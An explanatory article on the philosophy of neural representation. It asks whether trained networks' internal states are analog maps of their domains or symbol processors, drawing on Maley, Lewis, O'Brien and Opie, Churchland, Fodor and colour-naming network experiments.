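# Whether a trained neural network is an analog representation of its domain or a symbol processor

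## What do "analog representation", "symbol processor" and "neural network" mean?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Engineers give it many examples, and a training procedure gradually changes the connections until the outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes out the steps of the task. Neural networks classify images, play Go at championship level and, as large language models, write prose and computer code. After training, a network's internal states carry information about things outside it, such as colours, places or words. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about how the states carry this information.

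Some hold that a trained neural network works like a map or a scale model, in that relations among its internal states mirror relations in the domain it was trained on. Others hold that it works at least partly as a symbol processor, combining and recombining arbitrary tokens by rule, as a formal logic does. Four questions are easily confused here: whether the resemblance exists, whether its format is analog, whether the network uses it, and whether it is a resemblance to the world or only to the training data. Any answer depends on what "analog" and "symbol" mean, and both words have a complicated history.

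### Two thermometers

A liquid thermometer represents the temperature of a room by the height of a column of liquid, and a digital thermometer represents it by digits on a screen. The vehicle is the thing that represents, here the column or the digits. The target domain is what is represented, here the temperatures. A mapping pairs each temperature with the vehicle that stands for it, and the format is the way a whole system of vehicles is matched to contents.

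The two thermometers may be equally accurate, but they differ in format. The philosopher Corey Maley explains the difference in terms of height in *Structural and Analog Representation*. A 74 cm column, standing for 74 degrees, is taller than a 73 cm column. The digits "74" stand for a higher temperature than the digits "73", but they are only a different pattern and not a greater one.

So nobody can tell whether a vehicle is analog by examining it alone. In *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, Beck (2023) says that being analog, on accounts like Maley's, is like weight rather than mass, because the vehicle has the property only through its relation to something else. A single reading is not enough either. Maley observes in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* that a bar in a printed bar chart never moves but is still analog, because a larger value would have had a taller bar.

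### Analog does not mean continuous

In ordinary speech "analog" often means smooth and "digital" means stepped. Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) gave an influential, precise version of this distinction. It calls a system of representation analog if it is dense: between any two different marks there could be a third, and between any two numbers they stand for there is another number with its own mark. In a digital system the marks are separated, so one can in principle determine exactly which mark one has. John Haugeland (1981) emphasized copying instead, holding that a digital device reads and writes its tokens perfectly, whereas an analog device does so only approximately. Beck classes this separately as a "practical" conception, since it concerns what users can do with a representation, and something may be hard to copy for reasons unrelated to continuity.

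A clock whose second hand ticks is a problem for all of these views, because most people would still call it analog even though the hand has only 60 positions and anyone can tell them apart.

David Lewis's *Analog and Digital* (1971) gave better counterexamples. An analog computer takes in the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms. The operator might set the resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, or by turning a switch that adds one-ohm resistors to the circuit one at a time. The switch changes the resistance in steps, as a digital device would, but the amount of resistance still represents the number. Lewis also imagined a machine that multiplies with fluid. To multiply 3 by 17, the operator puts 3 grams in one vessel and 17 grams in another. The first vessel drains at one gram per second. While it drains, a reservoir empties into a third vessel at a rate proportional to the amount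 in the second, which here is 17 grams per second. After three seconds the first vessel is empty and the third holds 51 grams. The machine works the same way with one-gram metal pellets instead of liquid, and Lewis saw no reason to call that version a digital computer.

Lewis admitted that he did not know which kind of resistor real machines used. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, went through the engineering literature and found that stepped components were not uncommon. One, the step-function generator, had a rotating arm that touched one wire after another, and each wire tapped a resistor at a different point. As the arm turned, the output voltage jumped, for example from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1. Engineers used such parts because a smooth approximation to a jump introduces small errors that can build up as the computation runs.

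Haugeland had already answered Lewis by arguing that a device of that sort is digital, just as a stack of silver dollars is digital when a croupier counts it by height. Maley replies by describing what digital machines do. When a value rises from nine to ten, nine volts become ten volts in an analog computer. In a digital computer, 1001 becomes 1010, so one circuit element goes from zero volts to five, another goes from five to zero, and two stay the same. Connecting an analog computer to a digital one requires a converter. The step-function generator doesn't need one, because its output can go straight into the smooth parts of an analog computer.

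The history alone doesn't settle the matter, because defenders of the continuity view also appeal to engineers' usage. But neural networks provide a separate reason to set continuity aside. Textbooks call a network "analog" when its units take continuous values, and that definition would settle the question without any examination of what the network's states represent. Map theorists claim that relations among the states match relations among the things represented. This is a claim about mirroring, so the relevant view of the analog is the mirroring view, which descends from Lewis.

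Lewis restricted analog representation to physical magnitudes that are "primitive or almost primitive" in a good formulation of physics, such as voltage, resistance, or resistance to the nearest ohm. Without that restriction, "representation of numbers by physical magnitudes" is too broad a definition. One can take 36 voltages, read each as a 0 or a 1, and define by arithmetic a single quantity equal to the resulting binary number, which is also a physical magnitude in a generous sense. Maley drops the restriction and emphasizes how the representing and represented quantities vary together.

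### Mappings that preserve order

"Mirroring" is a metaphor for a homomorphism, which is a mapping between two sets that preserves a stated relation and may send several elements of the first set to one element of the second. The table shows three ways of representing a few temperatures. In each, the vehicle changes only in whole steps. The last column adapts an example from Maley's 2026 paper *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*.

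| Temperature (degrees) | Liquid column | Digital display | Scrambled column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.0 | 73 cm | "73" | 12 cm |
| 73.4 | 73 cm | "73" | 12 cm |
| 73.9 | 73 cm | "73" | 12 cm |
| 74.0 | 74 cm | "74" | 44 cm |
| 75.2 | 75 cm | "75" | 5 cm |

The ordinary liquid column preserves the order of the temperatures. If *h*(*t*) is the height that stands for temperature *t*, then *h*(*t*₁) ≤ *h*(*t*₂) whenever *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂. Three of the temperatures share one height, which the definition allows.

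Some philosophers require an isomorphism instead, a mapping that pairs elements one to one. Maley thinks this is too strict. If a thermometer's column moves in whole centimetres from 0 to 100, it has only 101 possible heights, too few to pair with the infinitely many temperatures there are if temperature is continuous. One could keep the pairing by saying that the thermometer represents only 101 temperatures, or 101 groups of them. But then a watch that ticks in seconds and a stopwatch that counts thousandths would represent different things, and it seems more natural to say that both represent time, the stopwatch more finely.

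This fineness is called resolution. Because it is limited, the room can get warmer without the column getting taller, as happens between 73.0 and 73.9, but the column never gets taller unless the room has got warmer.

The scrambled column shows how little a homomorphism requires. Its heights go 12, 44, 5 as the temperature rises, but we can invent a relation, "comes before", and stipulate that 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm. The mapping preserves that relation perfectly. If we can invent relations this way, almost any code preserves structure. To avoid this, Maley counts only the order that magnitudes already have, greater and less. By that standard the first column passes and the scrambled one fails, although both consist of liquid in a tube. The digits also fail, because "73" precedes "74" by a convention of counting, and neither pattern is larger than the other.

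With those pieces in place, Maley's definition is short. A representation *R* of a quantity *Q* is analog, with resolution *r*, if:

1. *R* has some property *P* whose amount specifies the amount of *Q*;
2. the amount of *P* is a monotonic function of the amount of *Q* (it never reverses direction), and this function is a homomorphism from *Q* to *P*;
3. any change in *P* reflects a change in *Q*, while a change in *Q* need show up in *P* only if it is larger than *r*.

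The definition classifies things that are already representations. Maley does not offer it to explain what makes something a representation, and a column of liquid that nobody reads and nothing responds to could meet the same mathematical conditions.

A thermometer varies along one dimension, while a grey photograph varies along several. The darkness of each point in the photograph varies with the light in the scene, and the points keep their relative positions, so a point to the left of another in the scene is also to its left in the print. On a floor plan, the individual marks, such as a dot for the lift and a dot for the exit, may have no magnitude, and only the distances and directions between them mirror the building. Maley argues that maps and scale models are therefore analog representations in the same sense as thermometers. This matters here because a neural network, if it is analog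 at all, is far more like a map than a thermometer.

### Symbol processors

We can add 33 and 34 with an analog representation or with symbols. The analog method is to lay a 33 mm rod end to end with a 34 mm rod and measure the total length, 67 mm. Schoolchildren use symbols when they write the numerals one above the other, look up 3 and 4 in a memorised table and write 7, then look up 3 and 3 and write 6. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, give addition by rules over decimal numerals as their first example of a computation on symbols.

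If we replace every "3" with a star, in both the sum and the table, the procedure runs exactly as before. The rods can't be swapped this way, because replacing the 33 mm rod with a 5 mm one gives the wrong answer. The shape of a symbol is arbitrary, as long as the rules can distinguish it from the other symbols.

Alan Turing gave the general theory of such procedures in 1936. As Michael Rescorla explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, a Turing machine has a tape of cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a scanner that is over one cell at a time and in one of finitely many states. For every combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists whether the scanner writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next. The table does not include what the symbols stand for.

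Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, turned this into a theory of intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which consist of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. A simple symbol can designate anything, but what a complex expression designates depends on which symbols are in it and how they are arranged. Newell and Simon conjectured that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The claim of necessity is the bolder one, because if it is right, any neural network with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system.

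The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the same idea to the mind. In his theory, thinking takes place in an inner language whose words combine into sentences. The words JOHN, LOVES and MARY can form either JOHN LOVES MARY or MARY LOVES JOHN, which would explain why a person who can think one of these thoughts can generally think the other. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), Fodor added the "formality condition", which states that mental processes have access only to the form of mental representations, never to their meaning.

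A symbol processor is a system whose tokens have an arbitrary form and combine into larger expressions that have them as parts, and whose rules depend only on form. Analog machines also meet the last condition. In Lewis's vessels, for example, the valve responds to an amount of fluid and has no access to the meaning of "seventeen". The difference is that the relevant physical property of the vessels grows as the number grows, while the forms of numerals need only be distinguishable.

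A representation can be neither analog nor symbolic, or it can be both. Lewis gave a formula for encoding numbers in voltages that is neither analog nor digital, though he said it would be of no use to anyone. Maley concedes that four strokes for the number four are both digital, because they are digits in places, and analog, because the number of strokes grows with the number represented.

### Neural networks

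Each unit of a neural network has an activation, which is a number. Each connection between units has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its own activation. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If two units with activations 0.8 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. With this function, the third unit's activation is also 0.30.

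In the simplest design, the units form layers. The input layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Its activations determine those of the next layer, and so on through the "hidden" layers to the output layer, whose activations the engineers read as the answer. A deep network has several hidden layers, sometimes hundreds. Other designs add loops that feed activity from later units back into earlier ones.

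The weights usually start at random, so the first answers are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Suppose the third unit above is the output, and it fell 0.20 short of the right answer for this example, 0.50. Both inputs were positive, so raising either weight would raise the output, and raising the first would raise it more because its input was larger. The procedure raises each weight slightly, in proportion to its input, say to 0.58 and −0.15. The same inputs now produce about 0.39. The procedure then moves on to the next example, and repeats this perhaps billions of times. Weights deep inside the network have no target to compare with, so engineers use backpropagation, a method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986. It works backwards from the output layer and calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter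 the final error. In the basic training of a language model, the right answer is the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Both could be vehicles of representation. An activation pattern might represent the current input, much as a thermometer reading represents the current temperature, and the weights might represent something more lasting.

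Theorists usually describe activation patterns geometrically. Take a hidden layer with three units. Any pattern over it is a list of three numbers, and three numbers fix a point in a space with three axes, one axis for each unit. This is the layer's activation space. Imagine a network that sorts colour samples, with the following (invented) patterns in its hidden layer:

| Sample | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
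|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Orange | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each axis. Red and orange are about 0.22 apart, and blue is more than 1.0 from either. The same formula works for a layer with thousands of units, though nobody can picture that space.

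The core of the proposal that a trained network is an analog of its domain is that distance, a magnitude, can represent likeness. If samples that look more alike lie closer together throughout the space, the order of the distances matches the order of the likenesses, much as distances on a map match distances between places. No single unit has to stand for redness or any other named property.

### Why the two descriptions seem to compete

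Neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s as a challenge to the theory of Newell, Simon and Fodor, and discussions have tended to oppose the two ever since. The usual summary is that classical computers manipulate symbols by rule, whereas a network has no symbols and spreads its information over all its weights and activations. Rescorla considers this contrast overdrawn. Engineers routinely run neural networks on digital computers, which are clear examples of symbol processors, and a neural network can be built to carry out a Turing machine's operations. A system can therefore fit one description at one level and the other at another, so proof that a device "is really" a network, or "is really" a digital computer, does little to rule out the other description.

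The two descriptions conflict more clearly when they apply to the same patterns in the network. If the colour space works as a map, the pattern for red, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), stands for red because it lies near orange and far from blue. Swapping the patterns for red and blue while leaving the others in place would make the map wrong. If the pattern is a symbol, it stands for red as the letters r-e-d do. The swap would then be harmless, provided that someone also changed the later weights to suit, just as the star could replace the "3" once the table had changed as well. The map account explains the network's success by the arrangement of the points, while the symbol account requires only that the points be distinct and that rules combine them properly.

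The layer's geometry alone doesn't determine which of these applies, just as the glass tube alone didn't determine whether the column was ordinary or scrambled. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes how many dimensions a medium can vary along from which of those dimensions the operations that use it are sensitive to, and holds that only the second concerns format. Three units provide three dimensions however they are used, but the weights leading out of the layer determine whether red's nearness to orange affects what the network does next.

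## Why have philosophers said that a trained network is an analog of its domain?

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, philosophers at the University of Adelaide, have given one of the fullest arguments that a trained network is an analog of its domain. They think a system with no rules separate from its representations must get its meaning from resemblance. Their experimental evidence comes from small networks that name colours, where they found a resemblance in both the activation patterns and the weights. Later tests on similar networks support their claim about activations much better than their claim about weights.

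### The argument from missing rules

O'Brien and Opie, in *Radical Connectionism* (2002), deny that thinking ever takes place in symbols. Many connectionists, who try to explain the mind by means of neural networks, would have agreed about perception but supposed that people think abstractly partly in the words of a language they have learned. In O'Brien and Opie's view, words are signals that set off thoughts, in other people and in ourselves, and the thoughts have some other format.

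To find out which format, they ask what could make a brain state about something else. It has to be a natural relation that does not presuppose meaning, and they see two candidates, causation and resemblance. The symbols in a digital computer do not resemble what they stand for, so theorists who took the mind to be a digital computer relied on causation. On a simple version of the causal theory, a mental symbol means "dog" because dogs cause it. These theorists could ignore the form of the symbols because separate rules determined what happened to them.

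A neural network has no such rules, and the same weights store what it has learned and do the processing. Training can only reshape the network's states until they suit the task. According to O'Brien and Opie, the states come to suit the task by growing to resemble its domain. They conclude that "connectionist representations are not symbols, but analogs".

The last step is the doubtful one, because training rewards correct outputs, which do not always require the network to resemble its domain. A network with enough units can memorise a telephone directory, where the numbers follow almost no pattern based on the names, and it too will have no rules apart from its weights. So a network without separate rules does not necessarily resemble its domain, and we need experiments to find out whether a given network does.

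### First-order and second-order resemblance

Two things have a first-order resemblance if they share a property. A paint chip represents a paint by having the same colour. Brains can't represent most things this way, since no pattern of neural activity is purple or weighs a tonne.

A second-order resemblance is a shared pattern of relations. In a set of paint chips, for example, if one paint is bolder than another, its chip is bolder too, so a decorator can compare paints by comparing chips. The chips share these relations with the paints because they share their colours, but two things can share relations without sharing such properties. In a liquid thermometer, the column is higher when the temperature is higher, although height and temperature are different properties.

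O'Brien and Opie define the idea formally. Let *V* be a set of vehicles with certain relations among them, and *O* a set of objects with relations of their own. The two systems resemble each other at second order if, for at least some of the vehicles and some of their relations, there are:

1. a one-to-one mapping from vehicles to objects, and
2. a one-to-one mapping from relations among vehicles to relations among objects, such that
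3. whenever a relation holds of some vehicles, the corresponding relation holds of the corresponding objects.

In the invented colour network of the previous section, the vehicles are the hidden patterns and the objects are the colour samples. The relation "*x* lies nearer to *y* than to *z*" corresponds to "*x* looks more like *y* than like *z*", and the third condition holds for red, orange and blue.

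The words "at least some" make this definition weaker than isomorphism, and in one way weaker than Maley's homomorphism, which has to cover the whole range of the quantity. The definition is also very easy to satisfy, because even the scrambled thermometer would meet it if we could invent whatever relations we liked. O'Brien and Opie therefore count only "structural resemblances", which rest on physical relations among the vehicles. This requirement may be a problem for networks that exist only as numbers in a digital computer.

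The definition doesn't require the objects to be physical, so they could be formulas of logic related by consistency. O'Brien and Opie use this to answer the objection that abstract thought needs symbols. They are right that a system of analogs could mirror an abstract domain, but this doesn't show that any network has done so for logic, and their examples are of pronunciation, faces and colours.

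### Three networks and their hidden layers

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, converts English spelling into speech sounds. Its simplest version has 80 hidden units. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes how researchers examined these units after training. They averaged the units' activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with /k/, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They then ran a cluster analysis, which joins the nearest points into groups and the nearest groups into larger groups. All the vowels formed one large group and the consonants another. The vowels grouped by letter, while the consonants grouped mainly by sound, with /p/ close to /b/. Networks that started from other random weights developed similar groups, although their individual units responded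 quite differently.

Garrison Cottrell's face network, a favourite example of the map view, has 4,096 inputs, one for each point of a 64 by 64 image, and 80 hidden units. After training on 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without faces, it identified 98% of new photographs of the same people. In photographs of strangers, it always detected a face and classified the person's sex correctly about 80% of the time. Its hidden space has a region for faces, which divides into male and female regions and then into a small region for each person. Because similar faces lie close together in this space, O'Brien and Opie take the activation patterns to structurally resemble human faces. Their claim covers only the hidden layer, not the whole network. Five of the eight output units give the person's name as an arbitrary string of ones and zeros, so similar faces need not have similar strings.

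Aarre Laakso and Cottrell designed the colour network to name the colours of printed cards from the light they reflect. A card's spectrum gives the amount of light it reflects at each of 61 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of five. The network has an input unit for each wavelength, three hidden units, and an output unit each for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They trained it on 523 spectra and used another 104 to decide when to stop. O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, repeated the experiment with their own networks. Because there are only three hidden units, one can plot the activation space. Each colour occupied its own region of that space, which a plane could separate from the others.

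Separate regions are weak evidence for a map, however. Each output unit's weighted sum and threshold divide the hidden space with a plane, so a network of this design can succeed only if planes can separate the hidden patterns. The labels used in training force all the reds together but do not determine where the reds lie relative to the purples or the greens, so the arrangement of the regions is the evidence that matters.

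### Churchland's maps, and whether two maps can match

The philosopher Paul Churchland had been emphasizing that arrangement since the 1980s. As Philosophy News summarises his account, training gives a network a many-dimensional map of similarities and differences rather than of a territory. A concept is a dense region of the map. Each category has a prototype, a central point for its most typical member, and the farther a sample is from that point, the less typical it is. A pinkish red would lie some way from the prototype for red.

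*Neurosemantics* (Churchland 2009) presents the approach as a way to solve the old problem of how to pair one person's concepts with another's so that the meaning stays the same. If concepts are positions on a map, two people share a concept when it has the same position on both their maps. Fodor and his fellow philosopher Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that two positions are comparable only if the maps have the same dimensions. To check that, we would have to know whether a dimension of one map means the same as a dimension of the other, which is the original problem again. The problem seems even harder for real networks, since one may have three hidden units and another ten.

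Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered by comparing the distances between hidden patterns in two networks given the same samples. In each network, they calculated the distance between the hidden patterns for every pair of samples, which for 627 samples gives 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances. They then calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances, which is 1 if the distances rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. The result doesn't depend on the number of units or on what any unit responds to. It also doesn't change if we rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly enlarge one network's hidden patterns.

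In networks with three to ten hidden units, trained on the full spectra, the distances between hidden-layer activations had an average correlation of 0.93 from one network to another. (Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.) These distances had a correlation of only 0.23 with the distances between the input spectra, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the input.

Laakso and Cottrell also trained networks on the three digits of each sample's serial number, which carries some information about colour because the samples were listed in order of colour. These networks matched one another just as well, again at 0.93, though they had received no information about wavelengths. Their correlation with the networks trained on spectra was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to shorter training, since an earlier experiment had given higher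 figures. Even so, networks can evidently develop a shared arrangement that differs from the arrangement of the colours.

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's measurement a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The axes of an activation space are units, while the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces. Laakso and Cottrell compared activation spaces. Even if they had shown that two networks are in similar states, they would need a further argument to show that the states have similar meanings. If you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that mine lacks. According to Fodor and Lepore, nothing in the geometry determines how much this difference matters.

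They also doubt that similarity of meaning would be of much use if we had it. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. If he were in a coma on his deathbed, his state would be quite similar to being dead, but the sentence would still be false.

Part of the reply doesn't apply to Laakso and Cottrell, who compared only distances and so never needed to interpret the axes or match dimensions. But the reply is right that their measurement assumes we already know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell labelled each point by the sample that had produced it, and they could not have got these labels from the geometry alone. Five points evenly spaced around a circle might stand for five hues or for five towns on a ring road, and they are connected with hues because coloured cards cause them. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point against Churchland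 when they ask why, if causes give the dimensions their meaning, causes shouldn't give every concept its meaning.

A mixed theory is probably the most defensible answer, one in which causes determine which domain a set of patterns represents and the arrangement of the patterns determines how they represent it. Resemblance would still matter, but less than O'Brien and Opie wanted when they offered it as the alternative to causation.

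### Testing the arrangement

Neither Churchland nor O'Brien and Opie had measured how closely the arrangement matched the colours themselves. Townsend (2023) did so in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis that Opie and O'Brien supervised, using 660 networks with between two and 25 hidden units. Each network named either the hue, the lightness or the saturation of a card. Townsend averaged the hidden patterns for each category to get a prototype, then compared the distances between prototypes with the distances in the Munsell system, which arranges colours by how they look to people, with hues around a circle and lightness and saturation each along a line. The average correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97.

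Networks that received the same spectra but learned different tasks had hidden-layer correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 for networks that learned the same task. The arrangement therefore depends on the task as well as the spectra.

The high correlations with the Munsell system still call for some caution. Five hues have only ten distances between them, and if the hues are evenly spaced on a circle, these take only two values, one for neighbours and one for the rest. A network can therefore get a high correlation by placing neighbouring hues closer together than the others. More importantly, Townsend also averaged the input spectra for each category, and the distances between these averages already had correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances between the hidden prototypes. Much of the arrangement was therefore already in the data once the samples were sorted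 by category. For individual samples in the hue task, though, the correlation between input and hidden distances was only 0.20 to 0.30, so training had moved the individual points a great deal.

The results for faces were more mixed. Townsend's face networks with five to 25 hidden units classified accurately, but the arrangement of the faces differed from one network to the next. Only networks with 80 hidden units, as many as Cottrell's, developed a consistent arrangement, and Townsend could not tell whether it reflected similarities among the faces or some artificial property of the images. This is a problem for the claim that networks succeed because they resemble their domains, since the smaller networks succeeded even though their differing arrangements can't all have mirrored the same similarities among faces.

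It is uncertain how much of this applies to large networks. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that colour categories also arise in a network trained without colour labels to recognise objects in natural images, so the effect is at least not limited to toy networks trained to output colour names. Comparing distances has become a standard method in neuroscience, called representational similarity analysis, but Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism, because two systems may have similar distances and still work differently.

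### Ramsey's objection and the weights

O'Brien and Opie saw another problem with the view that only activation patterns represent anything. They define a computation as a causal process whose course depends on the contents of the representations involved. But the weights produce the hidden patterns in the first stage of processing. If only the patterns represent anything, no representation drives that stage, and the network merely associates inputs with outputs. The problem is less serious for a deep network, because the patterns in each layer help determine those in the next. It still remains, because the weights determine every one of those steps and, on this view, represent nothing.

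The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997) that we would lose nothing by dropping the common claim that weights represent a network's knowledge, or by no longer calling hidden units representations. For weights, he compared networks with computer programs. A program encodes each command in a separate structure, so we can point to the one that governs a particular step. In a trained network, all the knowledge is spread over all the weights, and no weight encodes a particular command. Ramsey concluded that calling the weights representations explains nothing that a causal description would leave out.

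O'Brien and Opie accepted the challenge and looked for a resemblance in the weights, but their first attempt found none. They trained 20 colour networks to nearly 100% accuracy and calculated the correlation between the hidden-layer weights of each of the 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered randomly around zero, so networks that performed equally well had no overall similarity in their weights.

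This result is less surprising than it sounds, because hidden units have no fixed order. Two networks can work in exactly the same way even if unit 1 in one does what unit 3 does in the other, and comparing unit 1 with unit 1 would then show no similarity. It makes more sense to look at each hidden unit separately, as O'Brien and Opie did next. They call the weights leading into a unit its fan-in. In the colour network, a fan-in is a list of 61 weights, one for each wavelength, so one can plot it on the same axis as a spectrum.

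For this they used a simpler task, with about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. They calculated the mean spectrum of each colour and plotted it beside the fan-ins of a trained network with three hidden units. In the network they present as typical, the first hidden unit's fan-in had the shape of the mean blue spectrum, the second's had the shape of the mean red, and the third's the mean green. The relative sizes of the weights corresponded to the relative amounts of light at the different wavelengths.

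### Why a weight pattern can work as a filter

Mathematicians call a hidden unit's weighted sum the dot product of two lists, the weights **w** and the inputs **x**, and it has a geometrical meaning:

**w** · **x** = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … = |**w**| |**x**| cos *θ*

Here |**w**| and |**x**| are the lengths of the two lists considered as arrows, and *θ* is the angle between them. For arrows of given lengths, the dot product is greatest when they point the same way, that is, when the weights and the inputs have the same proportions. A unit whose weights have the shape of the mean red spectrum therefore responds strongly to spectra of that shape. Engineers use the same principle in a matched filter, which detects a known signal by multiplying the input by a copy of that signal.

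The dot product also grows with the length of the input, so a bright sample of the wrong colour can produce a large response. The table shows this with invented spectra with only three bands (short, middle and long wavelengths). The second set of weights is the first set with 0.5 subtracted from each weight.

| Sample | Reflected light | Response with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | Response with weights −0.4, −0.3, 0.4 |
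|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Blue | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.23 | −0.37 |
| White | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.08 | −0.27 |

With the first set of weights, the white sample gives a stronger response than the red one, but with the second set, only the red sample gives a positive response. The two sets differ in height on a graph but have the same shape, because the differences between the weights are the same in each set. O'Brien and Opie compared shapes, and shape alone does not determine how well a filter works.

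Even so, the finding gave them a reply to Ramsey. Although no single weight has a particular function, a fan-in does, and its shape determines that function. The fan-in's resemblance to the red spectra explains why the unit responds to red samples, and therefore why the network sorts them correctly. A list of weights and activations would show that the network succeeds but wouldn't explain why.

### What happens with more colours and more units

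The reply works only if fan-ins match categories, and O'Brien and Opie had chosen a task with three colours and three hidden units, so each unit could correspond to one colour. They also judged the match by eye and published results from only one network. Townsend repeated the comparison with all five colours. With five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled a mean spectrum and others did not. With two, three, four or 25 hidden units, the fan-ins showed no clear resemblance, and some had erratic, unrecognisable shapes. Networks of these sizes still named hues almost perfectly.

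Ramsey's description seems more accurate for such networks. Townsend suggests that the mean spectra may be present in complicated combinations spread over several fan-ins. If so, the knowledge is superimposed, as Ramsey said, and Townsend's suggestion assigns no role to any particular fan-in.

The way training works helps to explain both results. Because plain backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to its input, each example adds to the fan-in a scaled copy of its own spectrum, or subtracts one. By the end, the fan-in equals its random starting weights plus a weighted sum of the training spectra:

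**w**(final) = **w**(initial) + *c*₁**x**₁ + *c*₂**x**₂ + … + *c*ₙ**x**ₙ

Here **x**₁ to **x**ₙ are the training spectra, and each *c* is the net amount of that spectrum that training added or subtracted. If the *c* values for one hidden unit are large and positive for the reds and small for everything else, the sum looks like the mean red spectrum. If they are positive for some colours and negative for others, the fan-in records differences between colours and need not look like any of them. A network often needs these differences because its task is to tell colours apart.

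So a fan-in is a weighted summary of the training data, whether or not it looks like a category. The match in the three-colour network shows that such a summary can be close to an average. The fan-in may still represent something, since surveyors also compile maps from measurements, and a filter shaped like the average red spectrum works because it has that shape. But the fan-in resembles the instrument's readings of the cards. If the instrument had been badly calibrated, the weights would have taken the shape of the faulty spectra, and the network would still have passed every test made with the same instrument.

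## What makes a code analog, and can a digital computer hold one?

The colour experiments tested one relation, distance between activation patterns, and found that it matched the similarity of colours. If the researchers had been free to choose any relation, they would certainly have found a match, because any two sets of the same size share some relation. Maley's scrambled thermometer, which nobody would call analog, is an example. Its heights of 12, 44 and 5 cm stand for 0, 1 and 2 °C, and the mapping perfectly preserves a relation invented to fit it.

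An account of the analog format therefore has to limit which relations count. Maley limits them to the order of magnitudes, and a rival theory limits them to the relations that appear in the rules for interpreting the code. Maley's proposal is hard to apply to most neural networks because they run on digital chips, where a larger activation is not a larger amount of anything physical. The rival theory is hard to apply because nobody writes rules for interpreting a hidden layer.

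### The natural order of magnitudes

Maley requires the preserved relations to be "natural". He concedes that the word is contested, but he means only the order of greater and less that magnitudes already have. His 2026 paper also defends the broader thesis that analog representation and what philosophers of neuroscience call structural representation are the same kind. Chris Swoyer's standard definition of structural representation requires relations among the parts of the representation to mirror relations among the parts of the thing represented. Read literally, this definition would count the scrambled thermometer as a structural representation. Maley goes through the accepted examples and argues that the preserved relations always involve magnitudes. For example, neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring places in the visual field, so the preserved relations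 are distances and directions.

One might object that a map is a single object with many parts, whereas a thermometer has many possible states and is in only one at a time. Marco Facchin (2024) distinguishes four kinds of structural representation partly on this basis. Maley replies that the two cases differ only in what the representation varies with. A thermometer's column varies in height over time, and a photograph varies in greyness from place to place. A grid of thermometers, all read at once, is a heat map, and a series of photographs is a video. This reply is useful for neural networks, which are otherwise hard to classify because a hidden layer varies along many dimensions, like a map, but is in only one state at a time, like a thermometer.

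Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) distinguish analog from structural representation in *The Structure of Analog Representation*. They consider a mercury thermometer a paradigm of analog representation but not a structural representation, because people read off one height and do not compare pairs of heights. In their view, a structural representation requires further processing that takes the relations themselves as input. Maley thinks this confuses a representation with the computations that operate on it. A photograph, for example, has its format whether or not any mechanism processes it. If he is right, a network's format is a separate question from whether the network uses the resemblance, though in practice we may need to study the processing to find out which states are the representations.

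### Rules of interpretation

Lee and colleagues begin with a spy who taps out a message in Morse code and a geologist who taps out a pattern of seismic waves. The taps may be identical, yet the spy's are symbols and the geologist's are analog. So whether a representation is symbolic or analog must depend on the interpretation function, which assigns contents to vehicles such as the taps.

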